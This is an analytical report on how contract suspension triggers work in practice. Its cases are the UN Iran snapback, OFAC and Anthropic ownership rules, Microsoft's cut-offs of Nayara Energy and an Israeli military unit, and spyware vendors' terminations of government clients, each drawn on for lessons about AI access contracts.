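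The drawback is that one participant's belief is enough to start the countdown, and no panel or court checks whether that belief is right. Two features make the procedure less harsh. The returning sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts companies signed with Iran during the relief, provided those contracts complied with the deal. Iran also declared in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop honouring its commitments, so a government that used the snapback risked losing whatever restraint the deal still imposed on Iran.

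### Who may give notice

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, but it still sent the Council a notification in August 2020. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 names the United States as a participant and so gives it a "fixed right" to use the snapback. It said the deal was a non-binding political arrangement and that leaving it did not affect US rights under the resolution.

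Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, arguing that a state that had announced the end of its participation was no longer a participant. The Council's president declined to take the matter further. When Washington declared the sanctions restored that September, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he could not proceed while their status was uncertain. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

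The American reading had some support in the text, which lists the United States by name and doesn't say what happens if a participant leaves. But the episode showed that even an automatic trigger depends on others accepting that the party invoking it has the right to do so. The same gap could easily appear in an AI contract that lets "the parties" or "the oversight board" give notice, if one party later sells its business or the board loses its members.

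### The snapback of 2025

Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 and later enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. After Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of this material. Britain, France and Germany offered to delay the snapback if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for the uranium and returned to talks with Washington. The three countries told the Council on 12 August that the conditions for a snapback existed, according to a United Nations (2025) report, and gave formal notice on 28 August.

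They also faced a deadline, because the power to use the snapback would lapse on 18 October. An expiring power gives its holder a reason to use it even if waiting would otherwise be wiser, and the other side may conclude that it will lose its sanctions relief whatever it does. A trigger in an AI contract that lapsed on renewal would create the same pressure in the last months of the term.

No member submitted a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted in the first ten days, so South Korea, which held the presidency, submitted one (the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces the text). On 19 September four members voted for it, nine voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision failed a week later by the same margin. The US government dismissed that proposal as a "hollow effort" in an editorial on VOA, the American broadcaster. The sanctions returned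 on 27 September, according to a United Nations briefing, though it was already 28 September in Greenwich Mean Time.

With only four votes in favour, the draft would have failed even if no member had a veto. The reversed default still decided the outcome, because if the nine opponents had needed to pass a resolution imposing sanctions, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China would have vetoed it.

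Russia, China and Iran did not accept the result. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), opponents argued that a participant must first take its complaint through the deal's dispute procedure. Britain, France and Germany replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed it. The opponents answered that nobody had completed it, and that the three governments had themselves broken the deal by keeping some sanctions on Iran that they had promised to lift in 2023. The resolution does not make a notification depend on a completed dispute procedure, so the European reading fits the text better. But the Council has no judge to settle the question, and Russia still calls the snapback illegal.

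That disagreement has hampered enforcement. The snapback revived a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to monitor them, but the Council never approved the experts whom Guterres proposed. In September 2026, a day after the governors of the UN's nuclear agency voted to refer Iran to the Council, Russia and China opposed a push to reactivate the committee (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). A week later they vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although eleven members supported it (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The sanctions came back automatically, but the monitoring needed Council decisions that could still be vetoed. An AI contract could have the same fault if suspension followed automatically from a finding but the customer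 could refuse each year to reappoint the auditor.

The snapback did not keep Iran within the deal's limits either. One likely reason is that American sanctions had already taken away most of what Iran gained from the deal, so Iran had less to lose if UN sanctions returned.

### The 50% rule

The condition in Resolution 2231 depends on what one government believes. Banks and exporters need a more definite test, because they must decide every day whether a customer falls under sanctions. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and organisations that American companies may not deal with and whose property they must freeze. OFAC could not list every company these people and organisations own, so its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) extends the freeze to any entity at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly,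 by listed persons, even if the entity is not listed.

The guidance also requires companies to add up the stakes of different listed persons, which reversed OFAC's earlier position. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* gives an example. Two listed persons each own 25% of Company A, so the freeze covers it. One of them also controls Company B but owns only 45% of it, so the freeze does not cover Company B, and its shares in other firms are left out of ownership totals. If A and B each buy 30% of a third company, only A's 30% counts, so the freeze does not cover that company, even though listed persons own or control the holders of 60% of its shares.

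Clerks at different banks who apply this rule to the same accurate share register will reach the same answer, and customers can check their own position in advance. The condition is an observable fact of the kind Schelling recommended. A provider that applies it cannot be lenient towards a valuable customer, and the customer has little reason to fear a suspension based on suspicion.

The simplicity of the ownership test also causes its weaknesses. Mondaq's *OFAC Revises SDN Ownership Guidance* notes that the guidance concerns ownership, not control, so a listed oligarch can sell down to 49% and keep running the company through a shareholders' agreement or a loyal chairman. Registers can also list nominees in place of the real owners. The test ignores conduct as well. A ministry can keep its access by avoiding misuse, but a company that fails an ownership test can regain access only through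 a change in ownership, however well it behaves.

A government can suspend a precise ownership rule for political reasons, even when the rule is no harder to apply than before. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, applied a similar 50% test to affiliates of companies on its own restricted lists. It suspended the rule that November for a year. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the US and China.

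### Anthropic's ownership restriction

Anthropic adopted its own version of the ownership rule in September 2025. Its terms already barred use of its services in certain countries, including China, but companies from those countries were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of such jurisdictions, "regardless of where they operate". This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

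Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever the companies operate and whatever their staff want. It also feared that these companies would use Claude to build military applications or train competing models on its answers (distillation).

The restriction differs from OFAC's rule in two ways. OFAC's threshold is 50% or more, so it covers an evenly split joint venture, while Anthropic's numerical test requires more than 50%. Anthropic also bans control through ownership in general and gives majority ownership as one example. This lets it refuse a company like Cleary Gottlieb's Company B, but someone at Anthropic must judge whether a 45% holder controls the company, and the customer cannot settle the question from its share register alone.

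An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the company's new ownership rule would reduce its revenue by an amount in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Accepting that loss makes the rule more believable than a restriction on customers the company never had.

Enforcement has been harder. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) summarises a July 2026 *Financial Times* report that several Chinese companies were still using Claude. ByteDance reimbursed engineers who bought personal subscriptions and disguised their location. Other companies used foreign subsidiaries to get access through Microsoft's cloud service. Anthropic had also accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts for 29 million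 exchanges with the model. Anthropic said that it bans such accounts through detection systems it keeps updating, and that no other leading AI company restricts sales to Chinese-controlled firms abroad.

A provider can apply ownership rules only if it knows which company it is serving. An engineer may use a personal subscription, which has no corporate owner to check, and a reseller may be responsible for checking who owns a cloud customer. This problem should be smaller for governments, which usually sign contracts in their own names, but a ministry could also move a forbidden project to a contractor's account.

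American law has moved in a similar direction. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres need a licence for advanced chips if they provide significant computing to companies with headquarters in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It applies to rented computing power, not access to models, and what counts as "significant" is a matter of judgment.

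### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy is an Indian company with a large refinery at Vadinar, on India's west coast. It accounts for about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its petrol stations. The Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, and Kesani, a consortium whose owners include a Russian investment fund, owns another 49.13%. An ownership test that counted only Rosneft's shares would clear Nayara by less than one percentage point, while a test that also counted Kesani's whole stake as Russian would put it well over the limit.

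The EU did not need to calculate ownership shares because it listed Nayara by name. On 18 July 2025, the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1476* (2025) added Nayara to a list of entities subject to an asset freeze, on the grounds that Rosneft part-owned the refinery and that oil provides substantial revenue to the Russian government. The listing took effect on publication the next day. Anyone under EU jurisdiction then had to freeze Nayara's assets and could not make funds or "economic resources" available to it. On 20 July, Rosneft (2025) called the decision unjustified and illegal.

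Microsoft halted its services to Nayara on 22 July, four days after the listing, according to sources cited in Reuters' *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner Nayara takes Microsoft to court over outage* (2025). Employees lost Outlook email and Teams messaging, and Nayara said it could not reach its own data. PTI's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* (2025) dates the cut-off to 28 July, but Nayara was already in court by then, so 22 July is more plausible.

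Nayara complained that it received no notice, consultation or recourse. It moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, but could not recover old messages, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. It also petitioned the Delhi High Court for interim relief under India's arbitration law, arguing that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. The Indian government does not recognise unilateral sanctions.

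The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services at 10 a.m. on 30 July, just before the next hearing. Nayara said the court had disposed of the petition in its favour. According to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, however, the judge merely allowed Nayara to withdraw the petition and return if the problem recurred. The judge never ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services.

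Nayara also cut refinery output that month because it lacked fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). The email outage made the crisis harder to manage, but the listing would have caused it anyway.

### Why a cautious company cuts off too much

The EU does not seem to have ordered Microsoft to cut or restore the services, and *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) found no public evidence of either order. Guidance from the European Commission treats services as possible "economic resources", and Microsoft has staff and operations in Europe. Christakis's explanation is that a multinational in this position may find it safest to suspend a customer worldwide and then look for a lawful way to continue. Microsoft said only that it was discussing continuity of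 service with the EU, and nobody has published a licence or a letter of reassurance. The order of events suggests that the lawsuit sped up the restoration, but Microsoft might have restored the services without it.

A provider might suspend a customer even if it thinks service is probably legal. Suppose, with invented figures, that it earns $5 million a year from the customer and sees a 5% chance that regulators will treat continued service as a breach and fine it $200 million. The expected fine for continuing for a year is 0.05 × $200 million = $10 million, which is more than the revenue, so the provider suspends a customer that it is 95% sure it may serve. Sanctions lawyers call this over-compliance. If the contract made the provider pay $6 million for a wrongful suspension, suspending would cost it an expected 0.95 × $6 million = $5.7 million plus the $5 million in lost revenue. That total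 of $10.7 million is more than the expected fine, so the provider would continue.

Continuing service for a notice period costs the provider far less than continuing it for a full year. If the risk of a fine builds up evenly over the year, thirty more days of service carry an expected fine of about 0.8 and bring in about 0.4 of revenue, a net cost of roughly 0.4. The customer would have that month to copy its archive and find a replacement. Where the law clearly forbids all further service, the provider needs the regulator's permission even for this notice period. If the law is uncertain, abrupt suspension looks hard to justify, and letting the customer download its own data would address much of the harm at little risk.

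Christakis describes earlier cases that ended differently. In October 2019 Adobe announced it would shut off its design software in Venezuela to comply with an American executive order, but it restored service within weeks after obtaining a licence. The Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch subsidiary of Russia's Alfa Bank, went bankrupt in 2022 while still solvent. The United States and Britain had sanctioned its parent, and although the EU had not sanctioned the Dutch bank itself, other banks blocked its accounts and many of its digital suppliers indicated that they could not go on serving it. A licence a month later could not have revived it. The notice a customer gets should therefore depend partly on how long it can survive without the service.

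### When the trigger is someone else's law

A provider that ties suspension to sanctions law avoids much of the commitment problem, because it would owe a government a fine if it backed down. This works like Schelling's bet with a third party, except that the provider did not choose to make the bet. The provider can also truthfully tell an angry customer that it had no choice, and a customer that believes this has less reason to retaliate.

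Microsoft got little of that protection. Nayara said the decision rested "solely on Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, and the claim was persuasive because no regulator had publicly demanded the cut-off. The excuse weakens as the provider relies more on its own judgment, so it works best when the law plainly names the customer and the service. A provider could strengthen it by telling the customer exactly which provision it relies on and asking the regulator for a ruling before it acts.

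A provider that ties suspension to sanctions gives up control over when and how widely it suspends access. The EU chose when to list Nayara, and Britain listed it separately on 15 October 2025, according to Lursoft's *Nayara Energy Limited*. Any government with power over a provider can force a suspension, whether or not the customer has misused anything. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a June 2026 US order led Anthropic to disable two Claude models worldwide, although the company called the order disproportionate. A provider's promise to a foreign ministry never to suspend access arbitrarily therefore cannot cover suspensions required by the legislatures that govern it.

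Sanctions triggers also do little to restrain the government that writes the law. The US government can license a transaction, suspend a rule for the sake of a trade truce, or leave itself off the sanctions list. A provider that wants to limit what its own government does with a model has to put the limit in the contract and take the blame for enforcing it.

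## Spyware and phone-forensics vendors that cut off government clients

Companies that sell surveillance tools to governments have put similar limits in their contracts for years. Spyware secretly infects a phone and copies its messages, while forensic tools unlock a phone that police have seized and extract its contents. The vendors generally promise to sell only to governments that will use the tools lawfully against serious crime, and several have cut off customers they believed had broken that condition.

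### How a vendor keeps its hold

The customer usually runs these tools on its own premises, as it would in a customer-hosted AI deployment, but a spyware vendor can still disable its product by withholding updates. Spyware soon stops working without updates because it enters a phone through a flaw that the developers of the phone or its apps have not noticed, and it needs another way in once they fix that flaw. On 11 December 2024, WhatsApp's engineers found the flaw that Paragon Solutions, an Israeli vendor, was exploiting, and they closed it six days later, according to COPASIR's *Relazione sull’utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025), a report by the Italian parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. Forensic tools age more slowly, but they also need updates to open new phones.

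Access can also end when a licence expires, as Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti described in a 2022 investigation for the *New York Times*. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, needed a permit from Israel's defence ministry to serve Saudi Arabia. The permit lapsed in autumn 2020, and the ministry declined to renew it because of Saudi abuses. NSO could no longer do routine maintenance, and the Saudi systems began to crash. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman called Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whose office had the permit renewed, and Pegasus was soon running again. The expiry date meant that service stopped unless somebody acted, but it did not prevent a powerful customer from asking for a favour. An AI model does not need the same maintenance to keep working, so a provider that wanted access to end unless renewed would have to build in an expiry.

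Vendors can also ask to see logs. Graphite, Paragon's spyware, records each use in a database and an audit register, both on the customer's servers. The database holds the material collected from the target. The register lists every operation and login, including Paragon's own maintenance visits, and is the only one of the two that the customer cannot delete. Paragon told COPASIR that it does not know whom its customers target. It can check for misuse only if the customer lets it see the register.

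### Paragon and Italy

Italy's foreign intelligence service, AISE, bought Graphite in December 2023, and the domestic service, AISI, had a similar contract. The terms barred using Graphite against journalists and human rights activists. They also barred harming people merely because of their religion, ethnicity or political opinions, among other characteristics.

On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp warned users, seven of them with Italian numbers, that a spyware company had probably targeted their phones. Those who came forward included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, activists from a sea-rescue charity. A week later newspapers reported that the company, Paragon, had ended its Italian contracts. L'Indipendente's *Spionaggio informatico* (2025) attributed the decision to the Italian government's failure to answer the accusations.

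The parties still disagree about what happened. The accounts below come from COPASIR, LaPresse's *Spyware Paragon contract with Italy cancelled over Cancellato case* (2025) and *Graphite Caught*, a June 2025 report by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto laboratory that investigates spyware.

| Date in 2025 | Who | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Italian government | Nobody has ended any contract |
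| 5 June | COPASIR | Paragon and both services agreed on 14 February to stop using Graphite on new targets; a decision to end the contract came later |
| 9 June | Paragon | It cancelled the contracts because Italy declined its offer to check whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato |
| 9 June | Department coordinating the intelligence services | It refused the offer on national security grounds; the termination was not unilateral |

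L'Indipendente's *Attivisti sorvegliati e giornalisti spiati dallo Stato italiano* (2025) dates the final termination to 12 April, ten weeks after WhatsApp's warnings. The services had stopped using Graphite on new targets two months earlier, although COPASIR does not say that they stopped monitoring existing ones. Each side had a motive for its version of events. Paragon markets itself as the responsible vendor, so it gains from appearing strict, while an intelligence service would rather not admit that a supplier dropped it. Other customers cannot tell from this dispute whether Paragon would act against them without their consent.

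Paragon offered to check whether Graphite had been used on Cancellato, but the intelligence department refused, saying that giving Paragon access would expose its activities and damage its standing with foreign services. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case*, the department also considered the check invasive and its results unverifiable. COPASIR searched the systems itself instead. On 7 May its members entered Cancellato's number into the database and the audit register at both services, found nothing, and concluded that the services had not used Graphite on him.

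That was better than taking the services' word, but it depended on the software showing the members everything. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) asks whether the committee was trusting graphical interfaces. COPASIR's report is also inconsistent about whether the customer can delete collected data from the database without the vendor's help.

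COPASIR found that the services had used Graphite against Casarini and Caccia, with official authorisation. It reported that this respected the contract because the services had targeted the men over activities potentially linked to irregular immigration, not as human rights activists. On that reading the clause protects hardly anyone, since an intelligence service will always have some other reason for its interest in an activist. An auditor could check whether a target is an activist, but COPASIR's reading makes compliance depend on the service's purpose, the kind of condition Schelling advised against. The dates are also hard to reconcile. COPASIR wrote that the operation ended in May 2024 but that an undersecretary authorised Graphite for it that September, and Citizen Lab found the spyware on Casarini's phone on dates as late as 31 January 2025.

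More evidence about the journalists emerged after Italy lost the tool. Citizen Lab found that a single Paragon customer had targeted Ciro Pellegrino, Cancellato's colleague at Fanpage, and another European journalist. Italian prosecutors confirmed that Cancellato's phone was hacked, according to Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026). Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of ‘ethical spyware’* reports that the prosecutors dated attacks on three phones to the early hours of 14 December 2024 and thought they "may have been part of the same infection campaign".

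If so, suspicion falls on the Italian state, which has acknowledged targeting the two activists. But the prosecutors found no evidence linking the attack on Cancellato to AISI, and Paragon's foreign customers could also target Italian numbers. Paragon could probably help settle the matter, and in June 2025 it promised to cooperate with any official Italian request. *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026) reports that a year later the company had still not answered the requests Italian magistrates sent through Israel. *Chi ha spiato giornalisti, attivisti e manager utilizzando il software 'Graphite'* (Dagospia, 2026) reports that when COPASIR returned to the affair, the government maintained that its services had acted lawfully.

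Whether Italy bought a replacement for Graphite is not public. In November 2026, analysts found advanced spyware on the phone of Giorgia Linardi, spokeswoman for the rescue organisation Sea-Watch. *Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie* (Biselli, 2026) reports that it was apparently a different product from those used earlier against sea-rescue activists. Nobody has established who installed it, so the case does not prove that Italy replaced Graphite, but it does show that other products were available to those who wanted to spy on such activists.

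### Cellebrite and Serbia

Cellebrite, another Israeli company, sells police tools to unlock and copy phones. In December 2024 Amnesty International published "A Digital Prison", a report on Serbia. Police and intelligence officers there had used Cellebrite's products alongside spyware against journalists and environmental activists, according to the report's press release, *Serbia*. In some cases they used the tools to unlock a phone and install spyware on it, according to bne IntelliNews' *Cellebrite halts product use in Serbia after Amnesty warns over digital surveillance*.

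After an investigation, Cellebrite announced on 25 February 2025 that it had decided to stop "the relevant customers" from using its products "at this time". It cited its ethics and integrity policies but did not identify the customers or a contract clause they had broken. According to the Slavko Ćuruvija Foundation's *Cellebrite suspends services to Serbia after confirming its technology was misused* (2025), Cellebrite has access to its technology in use in Serbia. If that is right, the company was much better placed than Paragon to check the allegations and enforce a suspension.

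The review took about ten weeks, and the misuse continued during it. SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025) reports that on 25 December the authorities detained a student activist on the way to a ruling-party rally and used a Cellebrite tool on the student's phone. Amnesty published that case on 28 February, three days after the suspension. A company that needs weeks to investigate could restrict the accused units' access in the meantime, though this could interrupt lawful investigations if the accusation proves false.

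The words "at this time" left room for the customers to return, but Cellebrite published no conditions for restoring access. In *Serbia* (2025), Amnesty International proposed a condition for any further exports, an independent and effective system of oversight in Serbia. No replacement for the Cellebrite tools is publicly known, but Serbian activists and journalists also faced other products. In early 2025, Amnesty found that two Serbian journalists had been targeted with Pegasus. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that this was the third time in two years that Amnesty had documented Pegasus attacks on Serbian civil society.

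Cellebrite has not treated every report of misuse the same way. In early 2026, Citizen Lab attributed the unlocking of activists' phones in Jordan and Kenya to Cellebrite tools. When TechCrunch asked in February why the company had not acted as it had in Serbia, a spokesman replied that the situations were not comparable. Weaker evidence, for example, may justify the difference, but Cellebrite has never published its standard of proof, so other customers can hardly predict what would lead to a suspension.

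### NSO Group

NSO Group's contracts require customers to use its products only to prevent and investigate serious crime, including terrorism, and not to violate human rights, according to its *Human Rights Policy*. NSO conceded in its first *Transparency and Responsibility Report*, published in 2021, that customers sometimes break these terms. It reported that it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, losing more than $100 million in revenue. In a later report, covering 2022 and 2023, it said it had suspended or terminated six customers and lost $57 million. Court papers unsealed in November 2024 in WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO put the number of customers disconnected for abuse at ten.

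If the figures are accurate, NSO has given up substantial revenue to enforce its terms, which makes its suspension trigger more credible than one that has never been used. But NSO did not name the customers, so outsiders cannot check what evidence prompted each decision, how quickly access ended or whether the customer bought something else.

Reports of misuse continued. *EU lawmaker who investigated spyware abuse was hacked with Pegasus* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that someone infected the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a member of the European Parliament, while he served on its inquiry into spyware. That inquiry ended in 2023, well after NSO had begun publishing its enforcement figures. The figures may still be accurate, since a vendor can cut off some abusive customers and miss others, but the case suggests that the terminations did little to deter the remaining customers. Customers cannot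 judge their own risk from a termination if they never hear of it or do not know what caused it.

Amnesty International's *Global* (2025) records that in May 2025 an American jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp more than $167 million. A judge later cut the sum to about $4 million. The jury punished NSO for attacking WhatsApp's service, not for failing to suspend a customer, so the award gave the company little direct reason to enforce its human rights terms.

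NSO released its transparency report for 2025 in January 2026, as it sought to return to the American market. Hills reports in *NSO Group’s 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism* that the report leaves out the number of clients NSO rejected or terminated. That number was the only figure that showed outsiders NSO was suspending clients. The Record found no commitment to reform in the report.

### Who raised the alarm

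WhatsApp's security team and Citizen Lab uncovered the Paragon case through parallel investigations, and Amnesty uncovered the Cellebrite case. Neither vendor has said that its own monitoring had already found the problem. Microsoft's decision to cut services to an Israeli military unit also came after press reports.

Vendors reply that most enforcement is confidential. Their contracts with intelligence services are secret, they say, so the public learns only of the cases that outsiders expose. The argument has some merit, because NSO's ten disconnections became public only through a court case. But it does not help Paragon, which told COPASIR that it cannot see whom its customers target. A vendor without that information depends on others to find misuse, and even then the customer can refuse to open the logs.

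Governments have reasons to keep their systems closed to vendors. Euronews' *Polonia* (2026) reports that Pegasus sent data out of Poland without control, so governments have some reason to suspect that a vendor's access could serve a foreign state. An auditor whom both sides accept would answer that objection better than a vendor's inspection team.

Losing a tool has been the main penalty for a government, and often the only one. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, the maker of the Predator spyware, in February 2026. It was the first such conviction in Europe, and the court suspended the sentences pending appeal. Investigators have not identified the people who ordered the surveillance. Rijtano quotes Sophie in 't Veld, who led the European Parliament's inquiry, saying that governments "feel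 safe, untouchable".

States can also act against the people who expose them. COPASIR complained that messaging companies may reveal lawful intelligence operations when they warn users, and asked parliament and the government to consider new rules. One option was to have an official body check whether an operation is lawful before the company tells the target. Under such a rule, WhatsApp would have had to go through the Italian state before warning Cancellato, Casarini and Caccia.

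## Cloud contracts with Israel: Microsoft's cut-off and the Nimbus terms

Microsoft sells cloud services to Israel's defence ministry on standard commercial terms, and in September 2025 it relied on those terms to switch off some services to a military unit. Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government, including the defence ministry, through Project Nimbus, a cloud contract dating from 2021. According to leaked documents, the two companies agreed not to suspend the government's access even if it broke their rules.

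### The call archive

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's main signals intelligence unit, intercepts phone calls and other communications. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language *Local Call* reported that the unit had been storing recordings of Palestinians' calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, since 2022. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that the unit turned to Microsoft because its own systems could not hold the calls of an entire population. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though it is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200.

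The arrangement reportedly dates from a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's then commander, Yossi Sariel. The project was so secret that Microsoft's engineers had instructions not to name the unit, according to Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that officers used the stored calls to identify targets and prepare air strikes in Gaza. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), Microsoft says Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store.

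### Two reviews with different answers

Microsoft had already investigated its work for Israel's defense ministry once. In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of October 2023. That May, Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it sold the ministry cloud and AI services, including translation. It said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, and had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken the terms of service.

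In the statement, Microsoft also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what Israel did on clouds that other companies ran. Neither limit applied to Unit 8200's archive, which was on Microsoft's own servers. If the reporting is right, the archive had been there for about three years when Microsoft cleared the ministry.

On 15 August, nine days after the *Guardian* article, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants. It said the newspaper had made "additional and precise allegations", and that Microsoft's standard terms prohibited the use they described. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including how much Azure storage the ministry consumed in the Netherlands and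 its use of AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft was therefore disabling specified subscriptions (the accounts through which a customer buys Azure services) and specified storage and AI services.

Smith thanked the *Guardian*, saying its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. That is a fair explanation for part of the change, because a reviewer who knows which unit, data centre and kind of file to ask about will find more than a reviewer who asks whether anybody has harmed civilians. But the second review drew on financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages that Microsoft already had in May. Microsoft also had a public reason to search them, because the Associated Press had already reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to compile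 phone calls and text messages gathered through mass surveillance.

The staff Microsoft asked may also have given incomplete answers. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, from May 2026, reports that headquarters later investigated a claim that the Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. A review that relies on interviews depends on accurate answers, and the people who manage a government account have a lot to lose if the customer leaves.

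### Enforcing a policy without reading the data

Microsoft says that neither it nor Covington looked at the ministry's files. Its reasons were commercial as well as principled, since few governments would store sensitive data with a company that opened their files to check for misuse. A customer could also encrypt its data so that the company couldn't read it. A cloud provider enforcing a usage policy therefore has to rely mostly on bills, usage figures and its own staff's correspondence.

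These records show how much a customer uses but give little evidence of the purpose. Phone-quality audio at 64 kilobits per second takes up about 29 megabytes an hour, so 11,500 terabytes could hold roughly 400 million hours of calls, or a year of continuous video from nearly 600 border cameras recording at 5 megabits per second. A large bill for transcription and translation makes calls the more likely explanation, but an army also has ordinary reasons to translate Arabic.

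Records of storage and AI use can be weak evidence of mass surveillance when surveillance is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 10,000 large government archives contain mass surveillance data, and that a suspicious pattern of storage and AI use appears in 90% of those 100 and 5% of the other 9,900. The provider would then see the pattern in 90 surveillance archives and 495 others. If it suspended every customer that showed the pattern, it would be wrong about 85% of the time (495 out of 585).

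Suppose insiders tell a newspaper about one of these archives, and such testimony is 20 times as likely if the archive really contains surveillance data. The odds rise from 90:495 to 1,800:495, or a 78% chance. The provider then asks the customer for an explanation and gets none. If guilty customers are three times as likely as innocent ones to stay silent, the chance rises to 92%. This assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but they may not be. The newspaper's sources might have seen the usage figures themselves, for example. Silence is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because intelligence services refuse to explain themselves even when they have done nothing wrong.

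Microsoft's procedure went through similar stages. The company's final report of June 2026, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, says that Microsoft gave ministry representatives a chance to show that their use of the disabled services complied with the terms. This shifts some of the burden of proof to the customer, which knows how it used the services, without requiring the provider to read anyone's files. The arrangement would work better if the contract stated what explanation would suffice and how long the customer had to give it.

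Microsoft never published the standard of proof it applied. Neither Smith's message nor the final report states outright that the ministry had broken the terms, although the *Guardian* reported that Microsoft told Israeli officials so in private. Smith referred to evidence and to steps "to ensure compliance". This careful wording lowers the risk of a lawsuit and perhaps of a diplomatic dispute, but other customers can't tell how much evidence Microsoft would need to act against them.

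### What the unit lost

Microsoft cut off only some of the ministry's services. Its cybersecurity work for Israel and the ministry's other software and cloud contracts continued. The ministry controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance work to one of them, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*. Hossam Nasr, a fired Microsoft worker and an organiser of the protest group No Azure for Apartheid, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but said it affected only a small subset of services to one unit.

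An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* reported that, according to officials, Unit 8200 had expected the cut-off and backed up its data beforehand. The unit had plenty of warning, since fifty days passed between the *Guardian* article and Smith's announcement, and Microsoft was publicly investigating for most of that time.

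Sources said the unit hastily moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre in the weeks after the article appeared, and that it might be moving the data to Amazon's cloud, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Moving 8,000 terabytes within fifty days requires an average of about 15 gigabits per second, which large commercial data links can carry. Microsoft's final report mentions the press accounts of a planned transfer to a competitor but does not confirm them.

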